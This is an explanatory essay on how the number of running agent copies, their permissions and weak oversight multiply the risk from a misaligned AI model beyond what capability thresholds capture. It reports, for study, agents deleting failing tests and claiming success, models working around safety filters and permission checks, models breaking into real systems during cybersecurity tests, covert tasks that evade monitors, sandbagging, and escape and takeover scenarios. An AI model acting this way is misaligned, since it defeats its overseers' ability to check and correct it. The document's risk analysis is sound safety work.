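# Deployment scale, parallel copies and permissions as multipliers of AI misalignment risk

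## What capability thresholds measure and what they leave out

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the other companies that build the most advanced AI models test new models to decide which need stronger safeguards. In a typical test, one model answers questions or works through tasks in a controlled setup, and testers score the results. The same model may then run as thousands of coding agents, which write, run and change software with little supervision, each signed in with company credentials. 杨 reports in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering inside Anthropic at once in August 2026. The figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, statistics the company released to give outsiders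 a view of its work. Anthropic also analysed more than a billion decisions that its agents made that month.

A model has the same abilities in deployment as in testing, but in deployment far more copies of it are running, they can reach real systems, and people read only part of what they produce. One argument in AI safety is that these differences multiply the danger from a model that misbehaves, so tests of ability alone miss part of that danger.

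### How developers set and test a threshold

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tracks, how it tests for them and what safeguards follow. The research organisation METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published its first version that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write such policies, and four more have since joined. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve published frameworks. Nine of them contain capability thresholds, which are levels of tested ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards.

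The frameworks cover a small share of what can go wrong with AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes the risks suited to the frameworks as severe, credible, fast or irreversible, and greater with AI than with existing tools such as search engines. In practice, this means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, serious cyberattacks, and autonomous behaviour by AI systems.

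To set a threshold, a developer starts from a threat scenario, such as someone with an undergraduate science degree trying to make a biological weapon. Experts work out which steps such a person would have to complete and where most would fail. If most would fail for lack of hands-on laboratory skill, a model that could make up for it would be dangerous, so the developer sets the threshold there. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold of this kind, which a system reaches when it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage.

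The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes three common kinds of assessment. The one that takes the least work compares the new model's scores on standard benchmarks with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model does worse on all of them, testing can usually stop. A bottleneck assessment tests the particular skill that the experts identified, for example by checking whether the model can get a novice through a laboratory protocol. In a threat simulation, novices attempt a safe stand-in for the core steps of the whole scenario, with and without the model, and the testers measure how much more often they succeed with it. In all three, testers try to bring out everything the model can do, because a model that refuses a question or deliberately underperforms (which researchers call sandbagging) would otherwise look weaker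 than it is.

If test results show that a model has crossed a threshold, the developer applies safeguards. For the biological threshold above, Anthropic's safeguards include automatic filters on dangerous requests, with exemptions only for vetted users, and security controls against theft of the model. OpenAI's framework has two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. In practice, the link between test results and safeguards is looser than this suggests. Anthropic now writes that it cannot specify in much detail in advance which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold, and its recommendations for the industry ask developers for a strong argument that the model is safe.

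Developers consider deployment late in this procedure. The Frontier Model Forum separates "enabling capability thresholds", which concern what a model can do, from thresholds for acceptable deployment, which concern whether it is safe to release with its safeguards in place. Meta, for instance, considers whether it plans to keep a model closed, release it to a few users or publish its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Developers take up these questions seriously once a model has crossed the capability threshold, and they have much less reason to do so if it stays below.

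### Why developers measure ability and not risk

The obvious alternative is a risk threshold, which limits the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how other industries use them. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. An AI company might require that releasing a model increase the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by no more than a set number of percentage points.

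Flight-hours and plant-years are units of exposure. Multiplying the failure rate per flight-hour by the number of hours airlines fly gives an expected number of accidents. A biology benchmark score has no such unit, so multiplying it by 30,000 agents gives nothing meaningful. Koessler and colleagues suggest that an AI risk threshold could cover harm over twelve months and might need to have no territorial limit, since developers sell their services worldwide. An estimate on those terms would have to include every copy of the model running during the year.

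Developers settled on ability mostly because they could measure it. Regulators had started with a less direct measure, the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That number is easy to obtain but is a poor indicator of danger. Koessler and colleagues describe training computation as a rough proxy for ability, and ability as a better but imperfect proxy for risk. Moving from computation to ability to risk brings the developer closer to what matters but makes the measurement harder.

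In 2024, risk estimates were too unreliable to base decisions on alone. There were few past incidents to learn from, the events that worried people most were rare and extreme, which made them the hardest to estimate, and nobody understood well why AI systems fail. Relevant knowledge was also split between companies, which knew how people used their models, and governments, which knew about potential attackers. A company that must stay under a numerical limit also has a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

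The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) took much the same position the following February, describing capability thresholds as "an effective compromise" between computation and risk. It already acknowledged the omission that critics now point to: capability thresholds on their own may miss how people use a system after release, which could change its effect on society.

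In 2024, Koessler and colleagues objected that companies considered whether a capability could lead to disaster but neglected how likely that was. They thought this could make thresholds too strict, because attackers might never get access to the model or society might improve its defences. People concerned about deployment also object that thresholds neglect likelihood, but they fear that this makes thresholds too lax.

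Companies can now measure more than they used to. According to 杨, Anthropic's online monitoring blocked about one in 47,000 of its agents' decisions (0.002%) in August 2026. That figure isn't the share of decisions that were dangerous, and a risk estimate would also need to include the dangerous ones that the monitor missed.

### Terms for what a deployment adds

Even in the original account, risk depends on more than ability. Koessler and colleagues name other factors, including the number, capacity and willingness of malicious people who might use a model. Most threat scenarios in the frameworks involve such a person. If the concern is the model's own conduct, the model takes that person's place, and number, capacity and willingness all need counterparts that describe an AI system at work.

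Misalignment is behaviour or reasoning by a model that goes against what its developers and users intend, excluding honest mistakes. An agent shows misalignment if it deletes tests that it cannot get a program to pass and reports success, but not if it misreads the instructions and builds the wrong feature. Propensity is how often a model behaves in a given way when it has the chance. If the agent deletes the tests in one of every thousand runs in which it gets stuck (a run being one task or session from start to finish), its propensity to do so is 0.1%. Capability tests measure propensity poorly because testers push the model to show what it can do, which may differ from what it does unprompted in ordinary use.

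An instance is one running copy of a model. A company that sets one model to work on 500 bugs in 500 separate sessions has 500 instances, which all share the same weights and therefore the same trained-in habits.

What a model can do depends partly on its ability and partly on its affordances, which are the resources and opportunities for action that its environment provides, such as a browser, a code repository or a payment account. Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 includes affordances in its definition of sabotage. Under that definition, a model commits sabotage when it has "access to powerful affordances within an organization" and uses them on its own to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. At the time, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 internally more than any other model.

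A permission is what the people in charge allow a model to do with an affordance. They might allow one agent only to read a code repository, another to propose changes and a third to merge them into the product. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) reports that researchers at the security startup Hacktron, with help from Anthropic's Claude models, took over the ChatGPT accounts of OpenAI employees. They got into the company's internal code repository in less than 72 hours, through one employee's environment for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. There they opened a single harmless pull request (a proposal to change the code) and stopped. No model was misaligned in this case, but the human intruders got that far because of the access the agent's environment already had.

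Delegation means handing work to an AI system so that people no longer do it and may no longer check each step. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. 杨 reported that by August 2026 Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" here means that Claude did most of the work while people gave high-level instructions and supervised. None of the work measured was fully autonomous. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, and that staff have turned to building tools to monitor the agents.

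### The argument in four steps

With these terms the argument is short.

1. Developers intend a capability threshold to mark a level of danger, above which their ordinary safeguards are no longer enough.
2. The danger from a misaligned model depends on its deployment as well as on its ability.
3. Whoever sets a capability threshold therefore assumes some deployment, whether or not they write it down.
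4. When the real deployment is larger or more privileged than the assumed one, a model under the threshold can exceed the danger that the threshold marks.

Step 1 is close to a definition. Google DeepMind, for example, describes its thresholds as capability levels at which models may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without protective measures. A developer could still answer that a threshold is only a prompt for closer scrutiny, and the Frontier Model Forum does describe thresholds partly in those terms. On that reading, nobody declared models below the threshold safe, and the argument shows only that a threshold can fail to prompt scrutiny when it is needed.

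Step 2 is partly true by definition. Risk combines likelihood with severity, and more runs give a model more chances to do harm, so risk must depend to some extent on deployment. Only evidence can show how large that dependence is and what form it takes. A thousand copies may be hardly more dangerous than one if a single monitor catches every attempt, or much more than a thousand times as dangerous if the copies can combine their efforts. An answer about copies would not settle the separate questions about access and delegation.

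A capability threshold depends on an assumption about how the model will be deployed. Under the procedure that Koessler and colleagues recommend, an analyst finds the ability at which risk becomes unacceptable by tracing the path from ability to harm. For a misaligned agent, that path depends on how many copies are running and what they can access. The analyst might already have assumed the worst possible deployment, in which case no real deployment could be riskier. Something like this holds for biological weapons. A bottleneck assessment, as the Frontier Model Forum describes it, can show that the main obstacles would remain even if a model were widely shared, so adding users does not change the conclusion. The equivalent for misalignment would be unlimited copies with every permission and no oversight, and a developer who assumed that would probably have to treat almost any capable agent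 as over the threshold. Anthropic has instead worded one of its thresholds partly in terms of how heavily people rely on a system and what it can access.

Step 4 needs the most evidence. It applies only if real deployments go beyond what the people who set the thresholds had in mind, the model below the threshold has some propensity to misbehave, and the safeguards around it grow more slowly than its use. Limited ability can also reduce the risk. If a model cannot write a working cyberattack at all, 30,000 copies of it cannot either, and a weaker model may be easier to catch. But deleting a production database takes only one command and the permission to run it. Altering the results of safety research without anyone noticing requires a level of ability somewhere between the two.

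## How capability, propensity, volume and access combine into risk

An agent deletes a company's production database only if several conditions hold at once. Someone has to have started it, it has to take the wrong action, it needs permission to delete, and no person or safeguard may stop it in time. The damage then depends on what the database held and whether anyone kept a backup. The simplest estimate of risk multiplies these conditions, for one model over one year:

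*expected harm per year = runs × rate of seriously misaligned actions × share of those actions with access to something important × uncaught fraction × harm per event*

Expected harm is an average over the many ways a year could go. If the events are rare, most years will have none.

### What the factors mean and who controls them

The number of runs depends partly on the developer, which decides who can use the model and at what price, and partly on customers, who decide how many agents to start. A developer that uses its own model internally makes both decisions.

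Propensity is the model's rate of seriously misaligned actions per run. Developers control it mainly through training, but users affect it too. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes the model's willingness to take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, so a customer who sets harder tasks will probably see more of them. Published figures only approximate this rate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that monitors of internal use caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks, and very occasionally launching other agents with those checks turned off, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is one response from the model, and a long run contains many, so the rate per run could be higher. But all of these actions were attempts to finish the user's task, and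 many may not have been serious.

Whoever runs the surrounding systems sets the access share by granting permissions. At Anthropic, Mythos Preview had no permission to manage access controls, but it still had the opportunity to do most of the things that worried the company. Anthropic concluded that it couldn't rely on limited access alone to rule any of them out.

The uncaught fraction depends on the developer's monitoring and on the checks added by the organisation using the model. An action counts as caught only if someone stops it before it does damage. Much of Anthropic's monitoring happens after the fact, which may be soon enough to remove a hidden flaw from code but too late if a model has already copied itself to an outside computer. The fraction also depends on reviewers' time, which false alarms use up. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi's commentary on the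 company's August 2026 report of the same name, a second filter on Anthropic's monitors cut false alarms by a factor of about 185 but in two cases also threw out most of the real ones.

Harm per event is the factor that people control least directly. Organisations can lower it by keeping backups and separating critical systems. The harm can also be a higher chance of a later catastrophe, as in Anthropic's definition of sabotage. The company's example of a very large increase is one that makes a global catastrophe at least 50% more likely.

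Ability has no factor of its own. It affects the result only by changing the others.

### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical model does 2,000,000 runs a year and takes a seriously misaligned action in one run out of 100,000, or 20 times a year. In 5% of those cases, or one a year, the agent has access to something important. Safeguards miss one in five of these, and each one they miss does 1 unit of harm. The expected harm is therefore 0.2 units a year, or one harmful event every five years on average.

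| Invented example, per year | Starting point | Twice the runs | Twice the runs and twice the access share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 2,000,000 | 4,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Seriously misaligned actions | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Those with important access | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Expected harm, in units | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Doubling the runs doubles the expected harm, and doubling the access share as well quadruples it. The model hasn't changed, so it would get the same score on a capability test in every column. To bring the expected harm back to 0.2, the company would have to cut the uncaught fraction from 0.2 to 0.05 or train the model to misbehave a quarter as often. Similarly, if a developer trains its model to misbehave a tenth as often but sells ten times as many runs, the risk stays the same.

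### Where plain multiplication fails

The calculation above changed one or two factors and held the rest constant, but in real deployments several usually change together. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview to be the best-aligned model it had released, which suggests a low rate of misaligned actions. But it rated the overall risk as higher than for earlier models, though still "very low". Mythos Preview was more capable, particularly at getting around restrictions, and people used it more autonomously. Lowering only the rate of misaligned actions in the old estimate would have led to the conclusion that risk had fallen.

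Capability changes the uncaught fraction because a more skilled model can be better at hiding what it does. Anthropic tests this with LinuxArena, which measures how often a model completes a covert task without a monitor noticing. Mythos 5.1 did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as Mythos Preview, but Anthropic had strengthened its monitor in the meantime, which offset some of the difference. Against the new monitor, Mythos 5.1 went unnoticed 22% of the time without extended reasoning and 13.9% of the time with it. Mythos Preview went unnoticed 15% of the time in both settings against the old monitor. These results are for a model that is trying to hide, so they don't give the uncaught fraction for ordinary recklessness. They suggest, however, that an uncaught fraction measured for one model and one monitor may be wrong once either changes.

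Capability also raises harm per event, since an agent that can only delete files does less with a stolen password than one that can move through a company's network. People also give more access to a model they trust. If a model goes six months without an incident, its users have good reason to let it merge code without asking, and they will probably also read less of what it writes. A fall in the observed rate then raises the access share and the uncaught fraction.

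Even at a single moment, multiplying averages can give the wrong answer. The access share in the formula is the share of misaligned actions that happen where the agent has important access. The share of all runs with such access is easier to measure, but the two can differ a lot. Suppose that in the invented example 5% of runs have important access, but half of the misaligned actions happen in those runs because they involve the hardest tasks. Then 10 of the 20 actions have access, and the expected harm is 2 units a year instead of 0.2. Anthropic expects it to be rare, but possible, that the situations that bring out a rare misaligned action are also good opportunities to do damage. thezvi is more worried, because having enough leverage to gain a lot could itself be what triggers a model to misbehave. Multiplying averages can also overstate the harm, if a company watches its most privileged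 agents most closely.

An incident rate can depend heavily on which runs the analyst counts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, from many kinds of test and training, and found only those four cases, a rate of fewer than one in 100 million. But three of the four came from a set of about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude could have reached the internet. The rate in that set was roughly two in 100,000, more than 2,000 times higher. Neither rate describes ordinary work, because the four cases occurred in hacking tests run without the usual safeguards.

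Harm may also not grow in proportion to the number of events. If one agent has already deleted a database, a second agent's attempt to delete it does no further harm. After a bad enough incident, the company may switch the agents off and prevent later ones. In other cases, harm grows faster than the number of events. An IT department that can restore one system in an afternoon may be unable to restore twenty at once, and five altered experiments may change a conclusion that one would not. Assuming a fixed harm per event is reasonable for small, separate accidents but works poorly for harms that accumulate. Expected harm also doesn't distinguish frequent small losses from rare enormous ones. A 1-in-5,000 chance each year of a 1,000-unit disaster has the same expected harm as the invented example, 0.2 units, but few people would treat the two alike.

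Repeated attempts can make a misaligned model easier to catch. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that a model causing reversible harm would probably try more than once, that some attempts would happen where monitors are watching, and that staff would notice at least one and put things right. If safeguards miss each attempt with probability 0.2, and the misses are independent, four attempts in a row all get through only about once in 600 times. But the misses may not be independent, because copies of one model may all get through the same gap. thezvi also questions whether staff would notice, since Anthropic did not spot the break-ins in its own tests until events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. Staff might also fail to recognise a serious attempt among the milder misbehaviour they already tolerate.

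Multiplying the risk factors is better than adding them in one respect, because any factor near zero keeps the whole product low. A model that can only read public documents can do two billion runs without deleting a database. A company can therefore tolerate great uncertainty about propensity if it is sure about permissions. But it does have to be sure, because a thousandfold increase in runs cancels a thousandfold reduction in access, and an access share that looks like zero on paper may not be zero in practice, as the misconfigured tests showed.

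### Greenblatt on why risk rises with capability

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives three reasons why misalignment risk rises as models become more capable. First, serious misalignment becomes more likely. Models that can do more reasoning that people cannot read may come to deceive their developers strategically, and developers may not detect this or train it out. Second, people use more capable models more, let them take a wider range of actions and check them less. Third, a more capable model can do more harm. It is better able to sabotage computer security or safety research while doing its assigned job, and it has a better chance of escaping its developer's control. After an escape, it would also be more able to take power from humans, though Greenblatt thinks this would still be very hard.

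In the formula, the first reason raises the rate. Wider use raises the number of runs, the access share and, with less checking, the uncaught fraction. Greater skill at causing trouble raises the uncaught fraction and the harm per event. Because all of these can rise together, Greenblatt expects risk to climb steeply around the point where AI systems can replace large parts of human intellectual work. He offers figures as rough guesses. A model that makes AI research three times as fast would pose a risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover, if its developer made no special effort against hidden misalignment. The figure rises to about 5% for a model that makes research ten times as fast, and to 25% for one just able to automate AI research completely.

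According to Greenblatt, people have kept AI systems out of high-stakes work mostly because the systems weren't good enough for it. If use follows capability that closely, a capability threshold already captures most of the effect of deployment, and there is less reason to treat deployment as a separate danger. But two companies can give the same model very different permissions, and use can keep growing for months after a model's abilities are fixed. A later section compares how far these differences can make a less capable model riskier than a more capable one.

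### Anthropic's decomposition

By April 2026, Anthropic had said that a model does harm only if it attempts a harmful action and the attempt succeeds. Evidence about alignment helps estimate how likely an attempt is, and evidence about monitoring and security helps estimate how likely it is to succeed.

The August *Risk Report* gives a more formal definition. It defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm, after safeguards, from misaligned computations by the models it covers, which were Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model called Model 2. It excludes deliberately engineered misalignment and harm by routes other than the eight it examines, arguing that both add little. The eight include sabotaging safety research, planting hidden flaws in code and escaping to outside computers. The report then divides the remaining risk by type of misalignment. Known misalignment is misalignment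 that Anthropic has reason to think exists. Unknown misalignment is either pervasive, appearing across a broad range of inputs, or context-dependent, appearing under conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. For each type, the risk is the product of the probability that it occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that goes unmitigated.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability that it occurs | Expected harm if it occurs | Fraction unmitigated |
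|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen it | Low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | No separate rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low (one rating covers probability and harm) | See left | Low |

The number of runs is not one of the three factors. "Occurs" here means that the model has this kind of misalignment at all, so the effect of running it millions of times has to be included in the expected harm. That is legitimate, and Anthropic does mention volume in its supporting argument. It considers catastrophic harm from outside customers' use less likely than from its own, partly because it expects the volume to be lower. But the three factors alone don't show how the risk would change if Anthropic doubled the number of its internal agents. The formula with a separate term for runs is better suited to that question. Greenblatt's account also includes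 heavier use explicitly, though it describes change over successive models, while Anthropic's ratings apply to particular models at one date.

Anthropic concluded that the risk was "low". It had raised the rating from "very low" because the break-ins during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain, although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". In September, Anthropic judged that the core argument largely held for Mythos 5.1 and kept the rating at "low".

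### True by definition, hard to fill in

thezvi calls the decomposition an accounting identity, meaning that it is true whatever the facts are. Total risk does equal the sum of the expected harm from each misaligned computation, but nobody knows how to work out that sum, and the three factors would help if anyone could measure them. The same criticism applies to the five-factor formula. The ratings in words make matters worse, because words cannot be multiplied. If "low" means 10%, three low factors give one in a thousand. If it means 1%, they give one in a million.

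Estimates of these factors can also rest on the same assumption. Anthropic relies heavily on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the skills to get around oversight without leaving evidence. It acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. For illustration, suppose an analyst estimates a 1% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned and a 1% chance that monitors would miss it. Multiplying the two gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of undetected misalignment. But if both estimates depend on a premise that has a 5% chance of being false, and both probabilities would be close to 1 if it were false, the true chance is nearly 5%.

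Outsiders have had little chance to test the inputs. For METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight.

Still, an identity makes it easier to see where two people disagree than a bare rating of "low" would. thezvi accepts, on Anthropic's definitions, that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, but rejects the claim that the company would be somewhat likely to mitigate the harm from it. The objection is that a company is unlikely to have dealt with a problem it hasn't detected. This concerns one cell of the table, so Anthropic could answer it with evidence about that cell.

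A company can also use the formula without knowing every value. If it plans to double both runs and access, it must cut its uncaught fraction by three quarters to keep risk constant, whatever the model's rate of misbehavior, as long as that rate and the harm per event don't change. The company can count runs and permissions from its own records, and it can estimate the uncaught fraction by planting harmful actions and seeing how many get through. The rate of seriously misaligned actions is harder to estimate, because an action that happens once in 100,000 runs will usually not appear in a test of a few thousand.

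## How rare misbehaviour becomes likely over many runs

If a model takes a certain harmful action once in every 100,000 runs, a test of 3,000 runs has about a 3% chance of revealing it, but a company that runs the model a million times should expect about ten such actions.

### The chance of at least one event

Let p be the probability that a single run contains the harmful action, so that 1 − p is the probability that it doesn't. If the runs are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no effect on the others, the probability that two runs are both clean is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and the probability that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. In every other case there is at least one event:

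*chance of at least one event in n runs = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

For an action that happens once in 100,000 runs, the formula gives these results:

| Runs | Expected number of events | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

At first, the chance of at least one event grows in proportion to the number of runs. It then flattens out, since it can't pass 100%, while the expected number of events (n × p) keeps growing. The chance of at least one event matters most if a single event would be a disaster, but the expected number is more useful for deleted files or leaked passwords.

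The average number of harmful answers is easy to confuse with the chance of at least one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. That makes one harmful answer a day on average, but about 37% of days would have none and about 26% would have two or more.

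Angell and colleagues also tested the effect in practice by putting 313 harmful requests to five small open models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

In real use, p varies from run to run. An agent tidying a spreadsheet may have almost no chance of doing serious damage, while one stuck on an impossible task may be much more likely to do so. The chance that every run is clean is then the product of each run's chance of being clean, and a few risky runs can account for most of the risk.

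The assumption that runs are independent is stronger. If the behaviour occurs only when a faulty software update triggers it in 100 runs at once, but the long-run average is still one run in 100,000, then the chance of seeing it at all in 100,000 runs is only about 1%. When it does occur, 100 runs misbehave together.

### What a clean test rules out

If testers see no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate p could still be above zero. To find out how high it could be, statisticians usually look for the rate at which 1,000 clean runs would have only a 5% chance, by solving (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives 1,000 × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3 in 1,000, or 0.3%. The same steps give an upper bound of about 3/n for n clean runs, which is known as the rule of three.

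A rate of 0.3% would produce 3,000 events in a million runs. A clean test of 1,000 runs, meaning one with no misbehaviour, therefore can't distinguish a model that never misbehaves from one that would do so thousands of times a year in a large deployment. Lowering the upper bound on the rate to 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 clean runs, and a model at that rate would still produce ten events in a million runs.

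A developer can afford 300,000 runs when each is a short chat answer, but long agent tasks cost more. At ten hours each, 300,000 runs add up to more than 340 years of running time, which the developer would have to pay for and spread over many machines.

The rule also assumes that the test runs are a random sample of the situations the model will face in deployment, and that testers notice every failure. If they notice only half of the failures, the bound doubles. If the tests leave out the situations that cause the behaviour, the bound doesn't apply to deployment, however many runs the testers do.

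### Forecasting from near misses

Testers can learn more from a test with no failures if they measure how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this idea in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to forecast failures across far more queries than they test. For each query, they estimate the elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that the model refuses every time in a small test may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million.

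Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so Jones and colleagues look only at the top ten. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest probability represents roughly the 1-in-1,000 query, the second highest the 2-in-1,000 query, and so on. They apply two logarithms to each probability and plot the result against the logarithm of the query's rarity. The points for the rarest queries tend to lie near a straight line, and extending that line gives a forecast for queries too rare to appear in the test.

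Suppose, for example, that the 1-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the 1-in-1,000 query has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the method assumes it will do so again with each further factor of ten. The 1-in-10,000 query would then have a probability of about 0.2%, and the 1-in-100,000 query about 1.7%. A developer who had never seen a probability above 0.01% in testing would have reason to expect a query with a probability more than 100 times higher in a deployment of 100,000 queries.

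To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They treated a small part of each set as the test and a larger part as the deployment. In most experiments they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little compute. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten in 86% of cases. Across all the sizes they tried, they did so in 72% of cases. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1 in 10,000 would count as accurate if the true probability were 1 in 1,000.

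The researchers also tested the method on misaligned choices. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for different assistants, such as sales or medical assistants, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points. Developers most need forecasts for questions where no test instructions had made the misaligned answer more likely than not. On those questions, the average error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the simpler method.

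These results cover deployments at most about a thousand times larger than the test, and the queries in both came from the same source. For an agent, choosing between two written options is also very different from working for hours with real tools.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, explain how the forecast can be badly wrong. Suppose that one unusual kind of query makes up 1 in 10,000 of the traffic and is far more dangerous than the rest. A test of 1,000 queries has about a 90% chance of containing none of these. If so, the line describes only the common queries, and the forecast for a million queries is much too low. Schwarzer and Niekum also tested forecasts on real data. They took user messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with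 an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

Their remedy is to train the model so that its worst failures follow the line. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, a game about guarding a password and a grid with traps. On the real toxic messages, the typical improvement was about threefold. A developer could use this training to make known kinds of failure more predictable, but would still need examples of the rare dangerous inputs to train on.

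### Making rare failures common enough to count

Another approach is to make failures more frequent and then correct the estimate for that change. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activations to create an unsafe version, sample answers from it and reweight them. A harmful answer that is 1,000 times likelier from the unsafe version than from the original counts as a thousandth of an answer. They can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than plain repetition needs.

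The estimates depended heavily on wording. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B had about a 1-in-8-million chance of answering harmfully, but the chance rose to 28% for the worst of 25 innocent rewordings. A tester who tried only the original wording would have judged the model safe on that subject.

The method needs access to the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single answers from models without extended reasoning. The estimate also becomes erratic or collapses if the unsafe version rarely produces a kind of failure that the original model does produce. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) tries to reduce this problem by building the unsafe version in stages.

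Outsiders who can only send prompts and read replies can estimate how often a rare event occurs by reaching it through a chain of less rare ones. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate prompts, keep those with the most severe replies, generate more prompts like them and repeat. If each round keeps the worst tenth, three rounds reach events with a probability of about 1 in 1,000. They used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long replies. But the prompts are artificial strings of word fragments, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the results are not estimates of how common the behaviour is in deployment.

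### Replaying real conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) instead started from real ChatGPT conversations with an older model. They removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. An automated grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, and the team used the counts to forecast the model's behaviour after release. Once the model was released, they ran the same grader on real traffic to check the forecast.

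The forecasts generally came within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2, about 21 times as many, mostly because their test setup didn't match the real one closely enough. Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. But they beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by at least half.

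This method addresses much of the problem of unrepresentative tests, but the sample size still limits how rare an event it can detect. For new kinds of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues set their detection limit at about 0.003%, which is also the rule-of-three bound for 100,000 conversations with no misbehaviour. They note that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. By the formula above, the simulation would have less than a 10% chance of including such a failure.

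### Intrusions in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

Besides forecasting, developers can search the records of past runs. Anthropic found the first three of the break-ins mentioned in the previous section by reviewing 141,006 test runs in July 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes them.

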